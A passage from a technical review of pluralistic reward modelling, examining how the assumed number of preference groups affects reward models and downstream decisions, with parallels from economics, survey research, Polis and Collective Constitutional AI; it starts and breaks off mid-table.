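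| Heads | Factual accuracy | Scientific rigour | Creativity | Linguistic creativity | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4–34% | 8–23% | 71–90% | 78–95% | 70–96% |
| 3, 4, 10 | 96% | 90–95% | 19–33% | 13–28% | 29–39% |
| 9 | 87% | 89% | 46% | 65% | 94% |
| Single reward model | 42% | 33% | 68% | 87% | 88% |

Nine of the ten heads follow one of two opposed patterns. Six favour creative responses over accurate ones, and three favour accurate responses over creative ones. The remaining head, head 9, combines accuracy with humour. This grouping is an interpretation of the table, not how Shen and colleagues describe the heads. Other readers might separate heads 7 and 8 from the rest of the first group, since they penalise factual accuracy less. But it would be hard to argue from these numbers that the data contain ten distinct sets of preferences.

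The same table shows that most of the heads add little. Across the nine attributes, the best single head averages 77%. Choosing the better of two heads for each attribute gives at most 90%, three heads (4, 8 and 9) give 91.9%, and all ten give 92.1%. Yet accuracy fell when the researchers trained a model with five heads. This may be because a model with more heads is more likely to end up with three good ones, so the weaker result at K = 5 does not show that there are more than five groups.

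A similar pattern appears in HelpSteer2 with five heads. Three of them predict helpfulness with 81% to 83% accuracy and verbosity with 83% to 85%. The other two predict helpfulness with only 64% to 66% accuracy, but verbosity with 92% to 93%. The two sets of heads capture different preferences, but not opposite ones.

Zhou and colleagues found the same contrast between the data sets when they measured how closely the predictions of their eight heads agreed. On RPR, the heads split into two opposed groups, with strong negative correlations between them. On HelpSteer2, the heads formed clusters with positive correlations. They then labelled each head by the attributes it predicted best, and two heads received the same description, covering complexity and verbosity. Shen and colleagues call RPR human-labelled, but Zhou and colleagues describe it as a synthetic data set in which every criterion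 has a counterpart that reverses the preference. One would expect opposed groups of heads from such a design, so a model that finds them may have recovered a feature of how the data set was built.

### The best K depends on how much each person has answered

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on 30 simulated users of four simulated robots. Each user weighted three features of the robot's movement, such as stability and energy efficiency, and labelled short recordings as good or bad. The researchers used the silhouette score to measure how well PREC grouped the users. The score is near 1 when groups are compact and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap. PREC's average score fell from 0.64 with two groups to 0.61 with three and 0.54 with five. The k-means algorithm's score fell further, from 0.56 with two groups to 0.22 with five.

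By this measure, two groups describe the users best, but the groups that are easiest to separate need not be the ones that serve people best. When the researchers trained robots to serve the groups, the versions with three and five groups consistently outperformed rival methods on welfare. The researchers measured welfare by scoring each robot's behaviour with its users' own weights.

The best number of groups also depended on the amount of data. In one simulation, when each user had supplied 10 to 50 labels, grouping users worked much better than either a single policy or a separate policy for each person. With 500 labels each, separate policies gave the highest average welfare. The most useful number of policies rose from a handful to 30, even though the users' kinds of preference stayed the same. A K chosen for its performance therefore partly reflects how much data the developer has and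 may be a poor estimate of how many kinds of people there are.

### Whose preferences did these tests use?

Most of the evidence on K comes from simulated people or from preferences that researchers derived from attributes:

| Data | Source of the answers | Source of the groups | Numbers of groups tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF's annotators | GPT-4 | Assigned preferences | 1, 2 |
| PAL's personas | Simulated users | Assigned interests | 1 to 8 |
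| Reddit summaries | Real workers, with answers replaced by a rule | Preference for long or short summaries | 1, 2, 5, plus one model for each user |
| RPR | Synthetic, according to Zhou and colleagues | Nine attributes | 1, 4, 5, 8, 10, 12 |
| HelpSteer2 | Ratings by real people | Five attributes | 1, 4, 5, 8, 12 |
| PREC's robot users | Scripted users | Weights on three features | 2, 3, 5, plus one policy for all and one each |
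| Pick-a-Pic | Choices by real people | None | 1 |

HelpSteer2 contains real judgments, but the groups in these tests are attributes of responses. One person can value both correctness and brevity, so a head that specialises in one of them need not represent a distinct set of people. The chatbot developer may still find such a head useful, because users want different things from different prompts, but it is not evidence of how many preference groups the population contains.

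The effect of K was also much smaller outside the data with built-in conflicts. When Shen and colleagues trained on RPR, MiCRo with its router was 16 percentage points more accurate than a single reward model (K = 1). On HelpSteer2, the difference was 2 points. When they trained on about 700,000 preferences from existing data sets and tested on RPR, the single model reached 80%, MiCRo reached 81%, and a mixture with the same weights for every prompt reached 79%. The much lower accuracy of K = 1 on RPR therefore comes partly from training on pairs chosen for their disagreement.

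Chen and colleagues used a single prototype (K = 1) for Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of people's choices between AI-generated images. They reasoned that strict instructions had probably made annotators' choices uniform and that a small fraction of users had supplied much of the data. Their model was still more accurate than the previous best (70.5% compared with 68.0%), but with one prototype, the improvement cannot come from representing different groups. To create disagreement, they added colour filters to some images and made one group of users prefer red tones and the other blue. With equal numbers of filtered and original pairs, their pluralistic model was 95% accurate, compared with 75% for a model with one set of preferences.

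The original Reddit data offered something closer to a direct test, because each of the ten workers in the training set had compared at least 1,000 pairs of summaries, far more than the identification results require for a small number of groups. But Chen and colleagues used a version in which the rule about length replaced the workers' choices. Even with the original choices, ten people would be too few to show how preferences divide a wider population.

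## What have economics and value surveys found when they varied the assumed groups?

Transport economists, labour economists, psychologists and survey researchers have been inferring hidden differences between people for decades, often from larger samples of real people than reward-model researchers have used. Some have refitted similar data under different assumptions about how people differ.

### What travellers would pay to save an hour

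Economists who study choices among products or routes often use the mixed logit model. It gives each person their own weights, β, on the features of the options, such as cost and journey time. The share of people who pick option j is then

P(j) = ∫ [exp(β·x_j) / Σ_i exp(β·x_i)] f(β) dβ

where x_j lists the features of option j, the sum runs over all the options, and f describes how the weights vary across the population. If f consists of K separate points, this becomes a mixture model like those in pluralistic reward modelling. Choices among three or more options can in principle identify the whole of f, but analysts usually assume that it has a familiar shape, such as a normal distribution, and estimate only its mean and variance.

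The assumed shape matters when economists estimate the value of travel time, which is how much a person would pay to shorten a journey by an hour. Suppose a survey finds that half of travellers would pay €10 and 16% would pay €20. The three distributions below all fit both answers:

| Assumed distribution | Average value of an hour | Share with a negative value | Share who would pay over €50 |
|---|---|---|---|
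| Normal | €10.00 | 16% | Under 0.01% |
| Lognormal | €12.70 | 0% | 1% |
| Three groups, at €5, €15 and €25 | €11.60 | 0% | 0% |

A negative value means that someone would pay to make the journey longer. Zero is as far below the median as €20 is above it, so any symmetrical distribution that fits these answers puts 16% of people below zero. If nobody has a negative value, the answers imply an average of at least €6.60 but set no upper limit, because we can't tell from them how much the top 16% would pay.

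Hess, Bierlaire and Polak (2005), in *Estimation of value of travel-time savings using mixed logit models*, examined models that give some travellers a negative value for saving time. This may result from the shape of the distribution or from a feature the analyst has not measured, such as the chance to do something else while travelling. Leaving out such features can bias the weight on time, and Hess and colleagues warn that analysts may then wrongly conclude that some people dislike saving time. They recommend using distributions with upper and lower bounds and estimating those bounds from the data.

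The same problem can arise in models of moral preferences. Kim and colleagues assumed that each Moral Machine respondent's weights came from a bell-shaped distribution, which always implies that some people hold the reverse of the average preference. The estimated size of that minority may depend more on the assumed distribution than on respondents' choices.

Hess and Axhausen compared several distributions and concluded that the normal distribution can give valid estimates of the mean and variance, but analysts should infer nothing from its tails. The lognormal had very heavy tails, and the more flexible Johnson SB distribution did not perform well in every scenario. Fosgerau and Bierlaire (2006), however, cite research in which an unsuitable distribution seriously biased both the mean and forecasts. In the example above, if the lognormal were correct, an analyst who assumed a normal distribution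 would underestimate the average by about a fifth.

### Do job prospects fall, or do the remaining job seekers differ?

Labour economists face a similar problem when they study how long people stay unemployed. Suppose half of a group of job seekers each have a 50% chance of finding work each month, the other half each have a 10% chance, and these chances never change. The first half tend to find jobs sooner, so the people still looking increasingly come from the second half. The share of remaining job seekers who find work therefore falls from 30% in the first month to 24%, 19% and 16% in the next three.

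An economist who assumed that everyone was alike would conclude that a person's chances of finding a job nearly halve after three months without work, while one who assumed two fixed types of people would conclude that nobody's chances had changed. Under other assumptions about hidden differences, part of the decline would come from individuals' chances falling and part from a change in who is still unemployed.

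Singer and Heckman (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, found in both theoretical and empirical examples that estimates from duration data were very sensitive to the assumed distribution of hidden differences. Instead of assuming a smooth curve, they proposed estimating a set of discrete types, each with its own location and share. Economists usually call this the Heckman–Singer estimator. *Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity*, a simulation study of such models, describes a systematic way to choose the number of types and their locations.

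For a sample of unemployed workers, the new estimator's results agreed with standard theories of job search, while those of conventional estimators did not. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a researcher who chooses a method because its results agree with a theory cannot then use those results to test the theory.

*Estimating a Semi-Parametric Duration Model without Specifying Heterogeneity* notes that the estimator's rate of convergence and large-sample distribution were unknown, so analysts lacked the usual basis for calculating margins of error. In *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, Heckman and Taber give an example of a duration model that is identified but has no consistent estimator.

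More information about each person helps here, as it does with preference data. If the job seekers above became unemployed again with the same chances as before, 13% would find work in the first month both times, compared with 9% if everyone had the same 30% chance in the first month.

### One skewed population can look like two classes

Sterba and Bauer (2014) contrast two popular kinds of model that psychologists use to study how people change over time, such as how a child's behaviour develops with age. Latent class growth models sort people into discrete groups whose members follow the same path, while random coefficient growth models let people vary continuously.

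In 2003, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran tested a related method, the growth mixture model, which has several classes and allows variation within each. They simulated people from a single population with skewed measurements, then fitted models that assumed a normal distribution within each class. Models with more than one class tended to score better on standard criteria.

An analyst who assumes normal groups could easily mistake the tail of one population for a distinct minority. Suppose people's scores follow a gamma distribution with shape 4, which has one peak and a longer tail on the right. A mixture of two normal groups with equal variances can have the same mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are). In that mixture, one group contains 91% of people and the other 9%, and their averages are 2.4 standard deviations apart.

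The journal published several replies. In one, Bengt Muthén argued that researchers should check whether a model reproduces the shape of the data and whether its classes relate to other facts about people, such as later outcomes. In another, Robert Cudeck and Susan Henly argued that every model is an approximation, so researchers should ask whether a mixture is useful rather than whether it is true.

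Muthén's second check can identify useless classes, but a class may pass it even if it is only part of a continuum. If a continuous trait predicts later outcomes, people in its upper tail will have different outcomes from everyone else, even though no boundary separates them. Cudeck and Henly's defence works when classes are used for prediction, but it doesn't support claims about how many kinds of people exist.

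Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) describe how classes can approximate a continuous distribution. Each class's average marks a point on the distribution, and its share of people represents how many are near that point. They add that researchers often want to interpret these classes as literal subpopulations.

### How many value types does Europe have?

The European Social Survey regularly interviews national samples. In one part, respondents get 21 short descriptions of people with particular priorities, such as creativity, security or wealth, and say how much each person is like them. The questions come from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values.

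Researchers who sorted Europeans by their survey answers have reported between four and eight types. Vladimir Magun and Maksim Rudnev first found four using k-means. *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2013) then applied latent class analysis, a mixture model for survey answers, to 61,299 people in 33 countries and reported six. *The Stability of the Value Typology of Europeans* (Rudnev, Magun and Schmidt, 2014) found five in each of the 2008, 2010 and 2012 survey rounds. *Within-and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe* (Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt, 2016), a journal article covering 29 countries, also reported five. *Latent Profile Analysis of Human Values* (Schmidt, Seddig and colleagues, 2021) studied 41,293 people from a later round and reported eight.

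The choice of five depended on one statistical test. Rudnev and his co-authors fitted models with increasing numbers of classes, and the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria preferred every larger model that they managed to fit. They therefore turned to the Vuong–Lo–Mendell–Rubin test, which asks whether a model fits significantly better than one with one class fewer. These are the results for 2008:

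| Number of classes | Gain in log-likelihood from the last class added | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64,839 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 25,565 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 20,168 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 8,728 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 6,990 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 5,883 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 4,610 | 0.37 |

Although the p-value jumps at six classes, the sixth class improved the fit 80% as much as the fifth did. That improvement was about 12 times the penalty for the extra parameters under the paper's version of the Bayesian criterion. Using that criterion would have led to at least eight classes.

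Rudnev and colleagues also found that the five classes barely changed between rounds, with correlations of 0.976 to 0.997 between corresponding profiles. They concluded that the typology reflects the natural structure of European societies. This stability does show that the classes are not accidents of one sample, but fitting a fixed number of classes to a stable continuum would also produce similar classes in each round. For instance, splitting a normal distribution at its middle gives halves that average about 0.8 standard deviations below and above the mean in every large sample.

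In the later data, the same test gave a less clear result. A ninth cluster did not significantly improve the model, which pointed to eight, but an eleventh, twelfth, fourteenth, fifteenth and sixteenth did. A version of the test based on simulated data supported every added cluster, and the information criteria were still improving at 20. Schmidt and colleagues chose eight partly because an index of how compact and separate the clusters were also supported that number, and partly because the additional types made sense under Schwartz's theory.

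Differences in how the studies treated answering styles may explain much of the disagreement. Some people rate nearly everything high, and others rate nearly everything low. The 2013 analysis subtracted each person's average rating, and the 2014 analysis included a term for this tendency. Schmidt and colleagues left it in the data, and their three-cluster model was dominated by people who were positive about all the values and people who were negative about all of them. When they tried the 2013 adjustment on their own data, they also got fewer clusters.

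Subtracting the average does not remove differences in how strongly people distinguish between values. In the 2013 typology, the largest of the six classes (38% of Europeans) had the weakest preferences, and another (9%) had the strongest. Magun and colleagues think members of both classes probably had distinctive answering styles, but point out that the members' priorities also differed. Some of the eight clusters in the later study also differ mainly in intensity. For example, members of one strongly favour openness and concern for others, while members of another favour them moderately. This resembles the confusion of scale with taste in choice models. An analyst who counted only different orderings of values might report fewer than eight types.

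The best number of clusters also depended on what the researchers wanted to predict. Schmidt and colleagues measured how well a person's cluster predicted their other survey answers. Predictions improved little beyond about five clusters for demographic traits, and beyond about eight or nine for attitudes and opinions.

Conclusions about countries were more stable than the number of types. In both the four-cluster and six-class analyses, every type appeared in every country covered. In the six-class version, two classes that put concern for others well above personal success were more common in richer countries, and their combined share correlated at 0.85 with national income per person. In all three rounds of the five-class version, the share of people who favoured both openness and concern for others also rose with economic development.

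### Why three moral clusters?

In the Moral Machine study, Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries rather than individual people. They used Ward's method, which starts with each country as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the variation within clusters. The resulting tree can be divided into any number of clusters from 1 to 130.

The researchers used two indices of how compact and separate clusters are to choose a clustering method, not the number of clusters. They compared Ward's method with two other ways of merging countries and with k-means. With fewer than ten clusters, merging countries by average distance scored best on one index and k-means scored best on the other, so Ward's method did not rank first on either index at three clusters. One argument for a merging method was that it shows the structure within each cluster, which k-means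 does not.

In the study's supplement, Awad and colleagues also divided countries into nine clusters and compared these with the nine cultural groups on an established map of world values. About 59% of countries belonged to the most common cultural group in their cluster. When the researchers paired clusters with cultural groups one to one, 54% of countries matched. Both figures were far higher than those for random groupings. This is good evidence that moral choices follow cultural patterns, but the clusters would also match better than random groupings if countries were spread along a continuum.

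When countries are divided into three clusters, Japan and Pakistan are both in the Eastern cluster, and France and Mexico are both in the Southern one. Dividing them into nine clusters separates each pair. A carmaker that wrote one set of rules for each cluster would therefore treat Japan and Pakistan alike or differently depending on how many clusters the researchers chose.

The researchers also had to decide how much each moral preference should influence the clusters. They rescaled all nine so that countries varied equally on each. Before rescaling, the preference for staying on course over swerving ranged from about 0 to 0.09 across countries, while the preference for sparing humans over pets ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. Rescaling therefore made small differences in the first preference affect the clusters as much as far larger differences in the second.

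Some countries' scores were also uncertain. The number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. If 101 people each complete one session of 13 dilemmas, they give about 200 answers about age, and the country's score for sparing the young has a standard error of about 0.06. Most countries' scores on that preference were between about 0.4 and 0.6, so chance alone could move a country with few respondents a long way towards another cluster.

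Awad and colleagues repeated the clustering using only answers from people who had not opened the written descriptions, and got essentially the same tree. This makes it unlikely that language differences created the clusters, but it does not test the choice of three clusters.

Each country's nine scores are averages, so the method cannot show whether the country's residents agree. In the European value data, people within a country differed from each other much more than the country averages did. If moral preferences vary in the same way, many people in an "Eastern" country may be closer to the Western average than to their own country's.

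### From surveys to ratings of AI responses

In both the European surveys and the Moral Machine study, broad patterns held up better than the exact number of groups. The strongest Moral Machine preferences also changed little when the researchers reweighted the American respondents to match the national population by age, gender, income and education. Results were least reliable for people at the edges of a distribution, such as travellers with negative values of time or the 9% in the skewed example, and these are the people a developer needs to know about to protect a minority.

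Ratings of AI responses usually provide less information for separating people into groups than survey answers or travel choices do. Everyone in the European survey rates the same 21 descriptions, whereas LM Arena's voters wrote their own prompts and averaged fewer than three votes each. Moral Machine users rarely saw the same dilemma twice, but the website built its dilemmas from nine known factors, so the researchers could combine answers to different dilemmas. A chatbot's responses can differ in many ways that nobody has listed in advance. Economists studying travel choices can also use prices as a common unit for comparing people, which reward models lack.

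AI preference data have some advantages over value surveys. People choosing between two responses can't rate everything highly, which was one of the answering styles that complicated the European typologies, although they can when they score responses out of 100. The choices are also closer to what a developer needs to predict, since someone who says in a survey that security matters more than creativity may still prefer the more creative of two poems.

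## Which decisions change when people are grouped differently?

A pluralistic reward model estimates how much each group values each option, but a developer who must give everyone the same chatbot has to combine those estimates into one decision. Only some ways of combining them give the same decision regardless of how people are grouped.

Suppose 100 people form blocs of 60, 38 and 2, and a developer is choosing between two policies for a chatbot's behavior. On a scale from 0 to 1, policy A gives members of these blocs rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, while policy B gives them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. One model finds all three blocs (K = 3). Another finds two groups (K = 2) because it merges the bloc of 2 with the bloc of 38. The merged group's average reward is (38 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.67 from A and 0.595 from B.

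| Rule | A, two groups | B, two groups | A, three groups | B, three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over people | 0.748 | 0.598 | 0.748 | 0.598 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.735 | 0.598 | 0.533 | 0.567 |
| Maximin (the worst-off group) | 0.67 | 0.595 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Product of the groups' rewards | 0.536 | 0.357 | 0.056 | 0.18 |

The average over people favours A under both groupings. The other three rules favour A with two groups and B with three, although nobody's rewards have changed.

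### Weighting people or weighting groups

The average over people is the sum of each group's share times its reward, Σ π_k r_k. Merging two groups adds their shares and averages their rewards, weighted by share, so the sum stays the same. Regrouping people therefore cannot change a decision based on this average. The other rules ignore the shares, so a group of two counts as much as a group of 60.

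The maximin decision depends on whether the two people have their own group, not on how many groups there are. A model with K = 2 that separated them from the other 98 would also lead to B. With equal weighting, even splitting the bloc of 60 into two identical halves would switch the decision back to A, by 0.6 to 0.575.

Between these extremes, a developer can choose how much weight each group gets. *MPO* (2025) describes a weighted sum alongside the maximin rule, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. In the example, if the other blocs share the remaining weight in proportion to their size, B wins only if the bloc of two has a weight above 29%, more than 14 times its share of the population.

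Weighting groups by size does not by itself make a rule immune to regrouping. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, use a family of rules called p-means. For K groups, a p-mean is

(Σ π_k r_k^p)^(1/p), summed over k = 1, …, K

When p is 1, this is the average over people, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the reward of the worst-off group. With two groups, A wins for every p, because both groups prefer it. With three, A wins by 0.67 to 0.60 when p is −1, but B wins by 0.60 to 0.52 when p is −2. Whether the model identifies the badly off as a separate group matters more under rules that favour them more.

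A developer can also let the chatbot vary its behaviour at random. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes an axiom that ties the probability of each group's preferred response to the group's share of the population. Under the axiom's strictest form, the chatbot would follow A 98% of the time and B 2% of the time. If the model merged the two people with the 38, the chatbot would never follow B. This error about a tiny group would change only 2% of the chatbot's behaviour, whereas under the maximin rule it would change all of it.

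### When the small group is a mistake, and when it is not

Dirichlet process mixtures tend to produce tiny clusters that match no real group. Suppose the bloc of two is one of these, and its members' true rewards are 0.7 from A and 0.6 from B, like those of the 38. Policy A is then better for all 100 people, but the maximin rule still picks B because of the faulty estimate, and the average reward is 0.16 lower than it would be under A.

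The maximin rule is especially prone to such errors because it depends on the lowest estimate, and the estimates for small groups are the noisiest. Suppose everyone would approve of 70% of a policy's responses, and a model splits off ten clusters of two people who have each rated five responses. Even if the pairs were random, the lowest approval rate among the ten clusters would average about 47%. Clustering people by their answers would tend to lower it further.

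But a real minority of 2% may be the group the maximin rule is meant to protect. In the original example, the two people would get only 0.1 from A, but this doesn't show in the two-group model, which averages their rewards with those of 38 others. Chakraborty and colleagues, who brought the maximin rule to language-model training, prove a lower limit on how far a single reward model's parameters must be from those that suit a particular group. The limit is proportional to one minus the group's share, so among equally distinctive groups it is highest for the smallest. For such a group with 2% of the population, it is about two and a half times as high as for one with 60%.

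Which error is worse depends on what the rewards measure. Choosing B raises the two people's total reward by 0.8 and lowers the other 98 people's total by 15.8. If the rewards measure how pleasant the chatbot's tone is, B is a poor choice. But if a reward of 0.1 stands for advice that could seriously injure someone, many people would accept the larger loss to the 98. The statistical model can't determine which error is worse, but it does determine whether the developer notices the choice.

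### Do people's choices reveal the average?

The average reward over people stays the same when they are regrouped only if the developer knows the rewards. Anonymous choices between two options may not be enough to determine even which option has the higher average, and a standard reward model trained on such choices does not estimate the average.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, which is each response's average chance of beating the alternatives. With unlimited data, training adjusts each response's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals the observed one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses in the same order as the observed win rates. Every win counts the same however strongly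 the voter feels, except that people with stronger preferences vote more consistently.

In the 100-person example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 53.7% of anonymous votes would favour A. If A were worse than B for the two people by 10 instead of 0.4, B would be better on average across people, by 0.042. But A's share of the votes would fall only to 52.9%, so a single reward model would still score A higher.

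Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic case, a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grants less often. This slightly improves its answers for most users but badly harms the students who need the grants to afford college. The researchers also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide.

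The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer chose to compare. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of people and three responses. One type assigns the responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other assigns 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average. When the third response's share of those sampled for comparison rises from 2% to 4%, the trained model's top-ranked response changes from the second to the first, even though people's preferences and the grouping stay the same.

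To see how often this might happen with real opinions, the researchers estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle, the top answer by Borda count was only the second or third choice of each group, and a different answer had the highest average reward. Because the rewards came from a model of survey responses rather than direct measurements, the figures show that the problem is plausible at ordinary levels of disagreement, but they don't measure how often it affects chatbots.

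### Whose zero?

Even perfect knowledge of each group's choices is not enough to apply the maximin rule, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards leaves its choices unchanged but can change which option the rule picks. Suppose we add 0.6 to both rewards of the bloc of two, so that its members get 0.7 from A and 1.1 from B. The lowest reward is now 0.7 under A and 0.6 under B, so the maximin rule picks A even with three groups. The average over people still favours A by 0.15, because the constant raises both averages equally.

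Shirali and colleagues prove a general version of this point. More than one set of group rewards can be consistent with people's choices. Under mild conditions, a rule for combining the groups' rewards ranks responses the same way for every such set only if it is a weighted sum plus a constant. This excludes the maximin rule and the product. Shirali and colleagues favour the average, which weights people equally, but accept that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

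A developer who wants to protect the worst-off group can avoid the problem of the missing zero by measuring each group's loss relative to its own best option, as Chidambaram and colleagues did with EM-DPO. Adding a constant to any group's rewards then makes no difference, but the decision depends on the grouping as much as before. In the example, the largest loss with three groups is 0.4 under A, for the bloc of two, and 0.2 under B, for the bloc of 60, so B wins. With two groups, both prefer A, so the largest loss under A is zero and A wins.

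### Giving different people different answers

The conflict between A and B arises because everyone must get the same policy. If the chatbot could recognise the two people and give them B while giving everyone else A, the average would rise to 0.756 and nobody would get less than 0.5.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study chatbots that have some information about their users, such as saved settings. They measure success by distortion, which is the average reward a group would get from its best fixed policy divided by the average it actually gets. A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed policy would give the group 28% more. Earlier work by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang found the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee for a whole population from one comparison per person:

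(β / 2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

Here β is the rationality parameter, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The formula gives 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.5 when β is 5. Distortion can be worse when people choose more consistently, because their choices then reveal less about how strongly they feel.

Brodkey and colleagues extend this guarantee to every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, their method had an average distortion of 1.08 for the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same mix of responses.

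The developer must list the groups before training, and a minority left off the list gets no guarantee of its own. Adding groups takes little extra data in itself, because the amount needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. But the amount also grows in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group, so reaching the same accuracy for a group with 2% of the population takes 30 times as many comparisons in total as for one with 60%.

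### How Polis chooses its groups

Polis is an online platform for public consultation, used, for example, to debate regulating Uber in Taiwan. Participants submit short comments and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software turns these votes into opinion groups. It drops people who voted on fewer than seven comments and fills in each missing vote with the comment's average. It then places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map and runs the k-means algorithm for two, three, four and five groups. The software picks the number of groups with the best silhouette score, but only after that number has scored best at least four times in a row as new votes arrive, so that the number of groups on the screen doesn't change too often.

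Polis always reports between two and five groups, so even people who agree about nearly everything will be divided into at least two. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, a page by the nonprofit behind Polis, acknowledges that there is no one "right way" to detect the groups, and describes k-means as limited but predictable and easy to interpret.

Polis uses the groups to look for consensus. For each comment, it estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees, then multiplies these probabilities. Each estimate is one plus the number of group members who agreed, divided by two plus the number who voted. If a group consists of two people who both disagree, its estimate is 1/4 instead of zero. Those two people can't reduce the comment's score to zero, but they still keep it from exceeding 1/4, however popular the comment is with everyone else.

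According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, the score deliberately lets even one small, united group keep a comment from ranking highly, to protect against the tyranny of the majority. The page also says that the score can vary significantly with the chosen groups. Some of this variation comes from the number of groups alone. A comment that 80% of every group supports scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

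Blair and colleagues object to relying on a single division of people into groups. They applied Polis's method to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters could approve of as many of the 12 candidates as they liked. The method ranked François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval and supporters across the political spectrum, 11th. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, although her 43% approval was more concentrated. This may be because votes vary most for candidates whom about half the voters approve of, so an algorithm that looks for the largest differences may separate Bayrou's supporters from his opponents and then count him as divisive.

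Their alternative uses every candidate or comment to divide the voters into those who approve and those who don't, scores the other candidates or comments on each division, and averages the scores. Both versions they tested put Bayrou first. The result no longer depends on one clustering, but it depends on which comments people submit, since ten comments about the same dispute would give that dispute ten times the weight.

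They also hid some of the votes to see whether the rankings changed. Polis's ranking got noticeably worse when fewer than half the votes remained. When they imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show, its ranking with few votes remaining was negatively correlated with its ranking from the full data, while their own rankings stayed stable. This looks alarming because the median Polis data set in a public collection contains only 15.5% of the possible votes.

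But the test is harsher than a typical consultation, because with 12 candidates, a voter who keeps 15% of their votes has about two left. If votes go missing at random, the rule that drops people with fewer than seven votes would leave only about two of the 2,836 voters. In a consultation with hundreds of comments, someone who votes on 15% of them passes that threshold. The Bayrou result is stronger evidence against using a single division, because it came from complete data.

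### Writing principles for a chatbot

The AI developer Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis's groups to help decide how a language model should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults, who submitted 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should act and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable statements, 275 remained. Polis's standard method divided participants into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked the statements by multiplying the two groups' levels of agreement.

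They kept the highest-ranked statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution (a written list of principles) that Anthropic was using. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% agreement in each group. They then merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions and trained a model to follow them. This model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own list on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and it performed about equally well on language and mathematics.

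A third group would have lowered most scores, but that alone would not have changed the constitution, because the researchers kept a fixed number of ideas. A third group could change the constitution by changing the order of the statements. Suppose 90% of one group and 82% of the other agree with one statement, while 86% and 85% agree with another. The first statement scores higher, 0.738 to 0.731. Then suppose the second group splits into equal halves. If 95% of one half and 69% of the other agree with the first statement, while 85% of each half agrees with the second, the first statement's score falls to 0.59 and the second's to 0.62, reversing their order.

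Most of the constitution would probably stay the same if participants were grouped differently, because they agreed on most statements. Statements near the cutoff are the most likely to be affected, and there may be many of them, since the median score was 0.70. Huang and colleagues list the choice of aggregation method among the decisions that could affect how well the principles represent the public. They also published the anonymised votes and their code, so other researchers can recompute the list with three, four or five groups.

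## How can the fragility of a conclusion be measured?

Robust Bayesian analysis starts from a whole class of priors that a reasonable person might hold, and computes the highest and lowest values the conclusion can take across that class. An analyst who tries only a few priors may miss the one that would overturn the conclusion. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) traces the approach to George Box and Peter Huber, who appear to have introduced it independently. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed a general theory of such ranges, calls the ends the lower and upper probability. A decision is robust if every prior in the class leads to it.

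### Mixing in another prior

A popular class, which *Model selection and sensitivity analysis for sequence pattern models* (2008) takes from the statistician James Berger, contains every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq

Here π₀ is the base prior, the analyst's best attempt at stating what they believe, ε lies between 0 and 1, and q can be any other prior. With ε at 0.1, the analyst keeps 90% of the weight on the base prior and lets the other 10% be distributed in any way. Statisticians call the set of priors formed this way the ε-contamination class.

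Suppose a developer is unsure whether a population has one, two or three preference groups. The marginal likelihood of each K is the probability of the data given that number of groups, averaged over the prior on everything else in the model. Only the ratios matter, so we can set the first to 1:

| Number of groups, K | Base prior | Marginal likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
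| 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

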